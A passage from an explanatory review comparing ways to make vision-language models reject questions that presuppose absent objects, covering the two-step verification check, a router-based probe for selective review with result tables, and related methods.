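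None of the eleven prompts names an object, so the model never learns that whatever a question mentions must be in the image. CaptionOPD raised Qwen3.5-9B's average on eight tests of fine-detail perception from 61.1% to 71.6%, compared with 69.5% for the best of five similar methods that train on questions. The only evidence that it helps with false premises, though, is the selected examples with the scooter, the figurine and the strawberries. The model also never practises rejecting a false premise during training.

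### Checking before or after the answer

Models usually do better when questions are explicit, so one check is to start with an explicit question. For example, software could extract "baseball cap" from the user's question, ask the model whether the image contains a baseball cap, and pass on the original question only if the answer is yes.

On HalluScope, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly denies 85.3% of the plausible absent objects when asked directly, so the two-step procedure would reject at least that share of the presuppositions about them. That is more than the 82.8% the model reached after HalluVL-DPO, and the procedure needs no training. It would also wrongly reject presuppositions about the 6.7% of present objects that the model misses when asked directly, which puts the break-even share at 20% or less. For LLaVA-1.5, the procedure would reject at least 58.5% of false presuppositions, far more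 than the original 5.9% but fewer than after HalluVL-DPO.

Khayatan and colleagues don't include this comparison, although it is a natural baseline for any method that needs training. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic for objects that are present in the image, because HalluScope uses ones that fit the scene, which makes them easier to recognise. The procedure also requires an extra, very short reply for every question.

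Guo and colleagues (the routing study) reduce the cost by checking only the questions that look suspicious. Their method works with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. It has four steps:

1. A program with fixed rules finds the object's name in the question, such as "dog" in "What color is the dog?"
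2. While the model reads the question, the method records the router's probability for every expert at that word. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 48 layers with 128 experts each give 6,144 numbers.
3. A linear probe turns these numbers into a score for how likely it is that the dog is absent.
4. If the score is below a threshold, the model answers as usual. If not, it starts again with the instruction to verify that there is a dog.

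Guo and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 pairs of photographs, one original and one with the object edited out. It was right 98.5% of the time on new pairs from the same dataset. The table compares Qwen3-VL's results when it never reviews, always reviews, or reviews only when the probe triggers a review.

| | Object absent | Object present | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA-Inpaint, no review | 37.2% | 96.3% | |
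| GQA-Inpaint, always | 83.2% | 89.3% | 13% |
| GQA-Inpaint, selective | 82.5% | 95.5% | 2% |
| OBER, no review | 66.8% | 100.0% | |
| OBER, always | 95.8% | 94.8% | 15% |
| OBER, selective | 95.8% | 95.3% | 14% |

On GQA-Inpaint, selective review keeps nearly all the benefit of always reviewing and removes most of the over-rejection. With a break-even share of 2%, it would be worthwhile in almost any setting. On OBER, which the probe wasn't trained on, selective review is hardly better than always reviewing, because the probe caught 99% of the absent objects but also flagged 69% of the present ones.

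This difference greatly affects how many questions the method would review. Half the objects in each test set are absent, which is unlikely in practice. If 10% of questions had false premises, the method would review about 11% of all questions with GQA-Inpaint's error rates, but 72% with OBER's. Choosing a new threshold with labelled OBER images reduced false alarms to 39% of present objects, which is still high. Guo and colleagues count the reviews but don't measure the time or energy they take.

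The probe may also have learned to detect traces of editing rather than the absence of an object. In its training data, every photograph with a missing object had been edited, and every other photograph was an original. Such a probe would do very well on GQA-Inpaint and less well on images edited in another way, which matches the results. Asking about a visible object in a photograph with something else edited out would test for this.

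A probe on the hidden states of a single early layer was right 98.7% of the time, so the method doesn't depend on routing, and similar checks should be possible in models without experts. But these checks require access to the model's internal states, which users of a commercial model don't have.

Other methods work without a trained probe. As Guo and colleagues describe them, RSP triggers verification when the model's attention is unusually spread out or its confidence in the first token is low. VDGD has the model describe the image first and uses the description to guide the answer, while Woodpecker verifies the claims in an answer after the model writes it. A confidence signal would miss cases where the model confidently accepts a false premise. Relying on a description could lead to over-rejection, because people and models both leave things out of descriptions, so a cap that the description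 doesn't mention may still be in the photograph.
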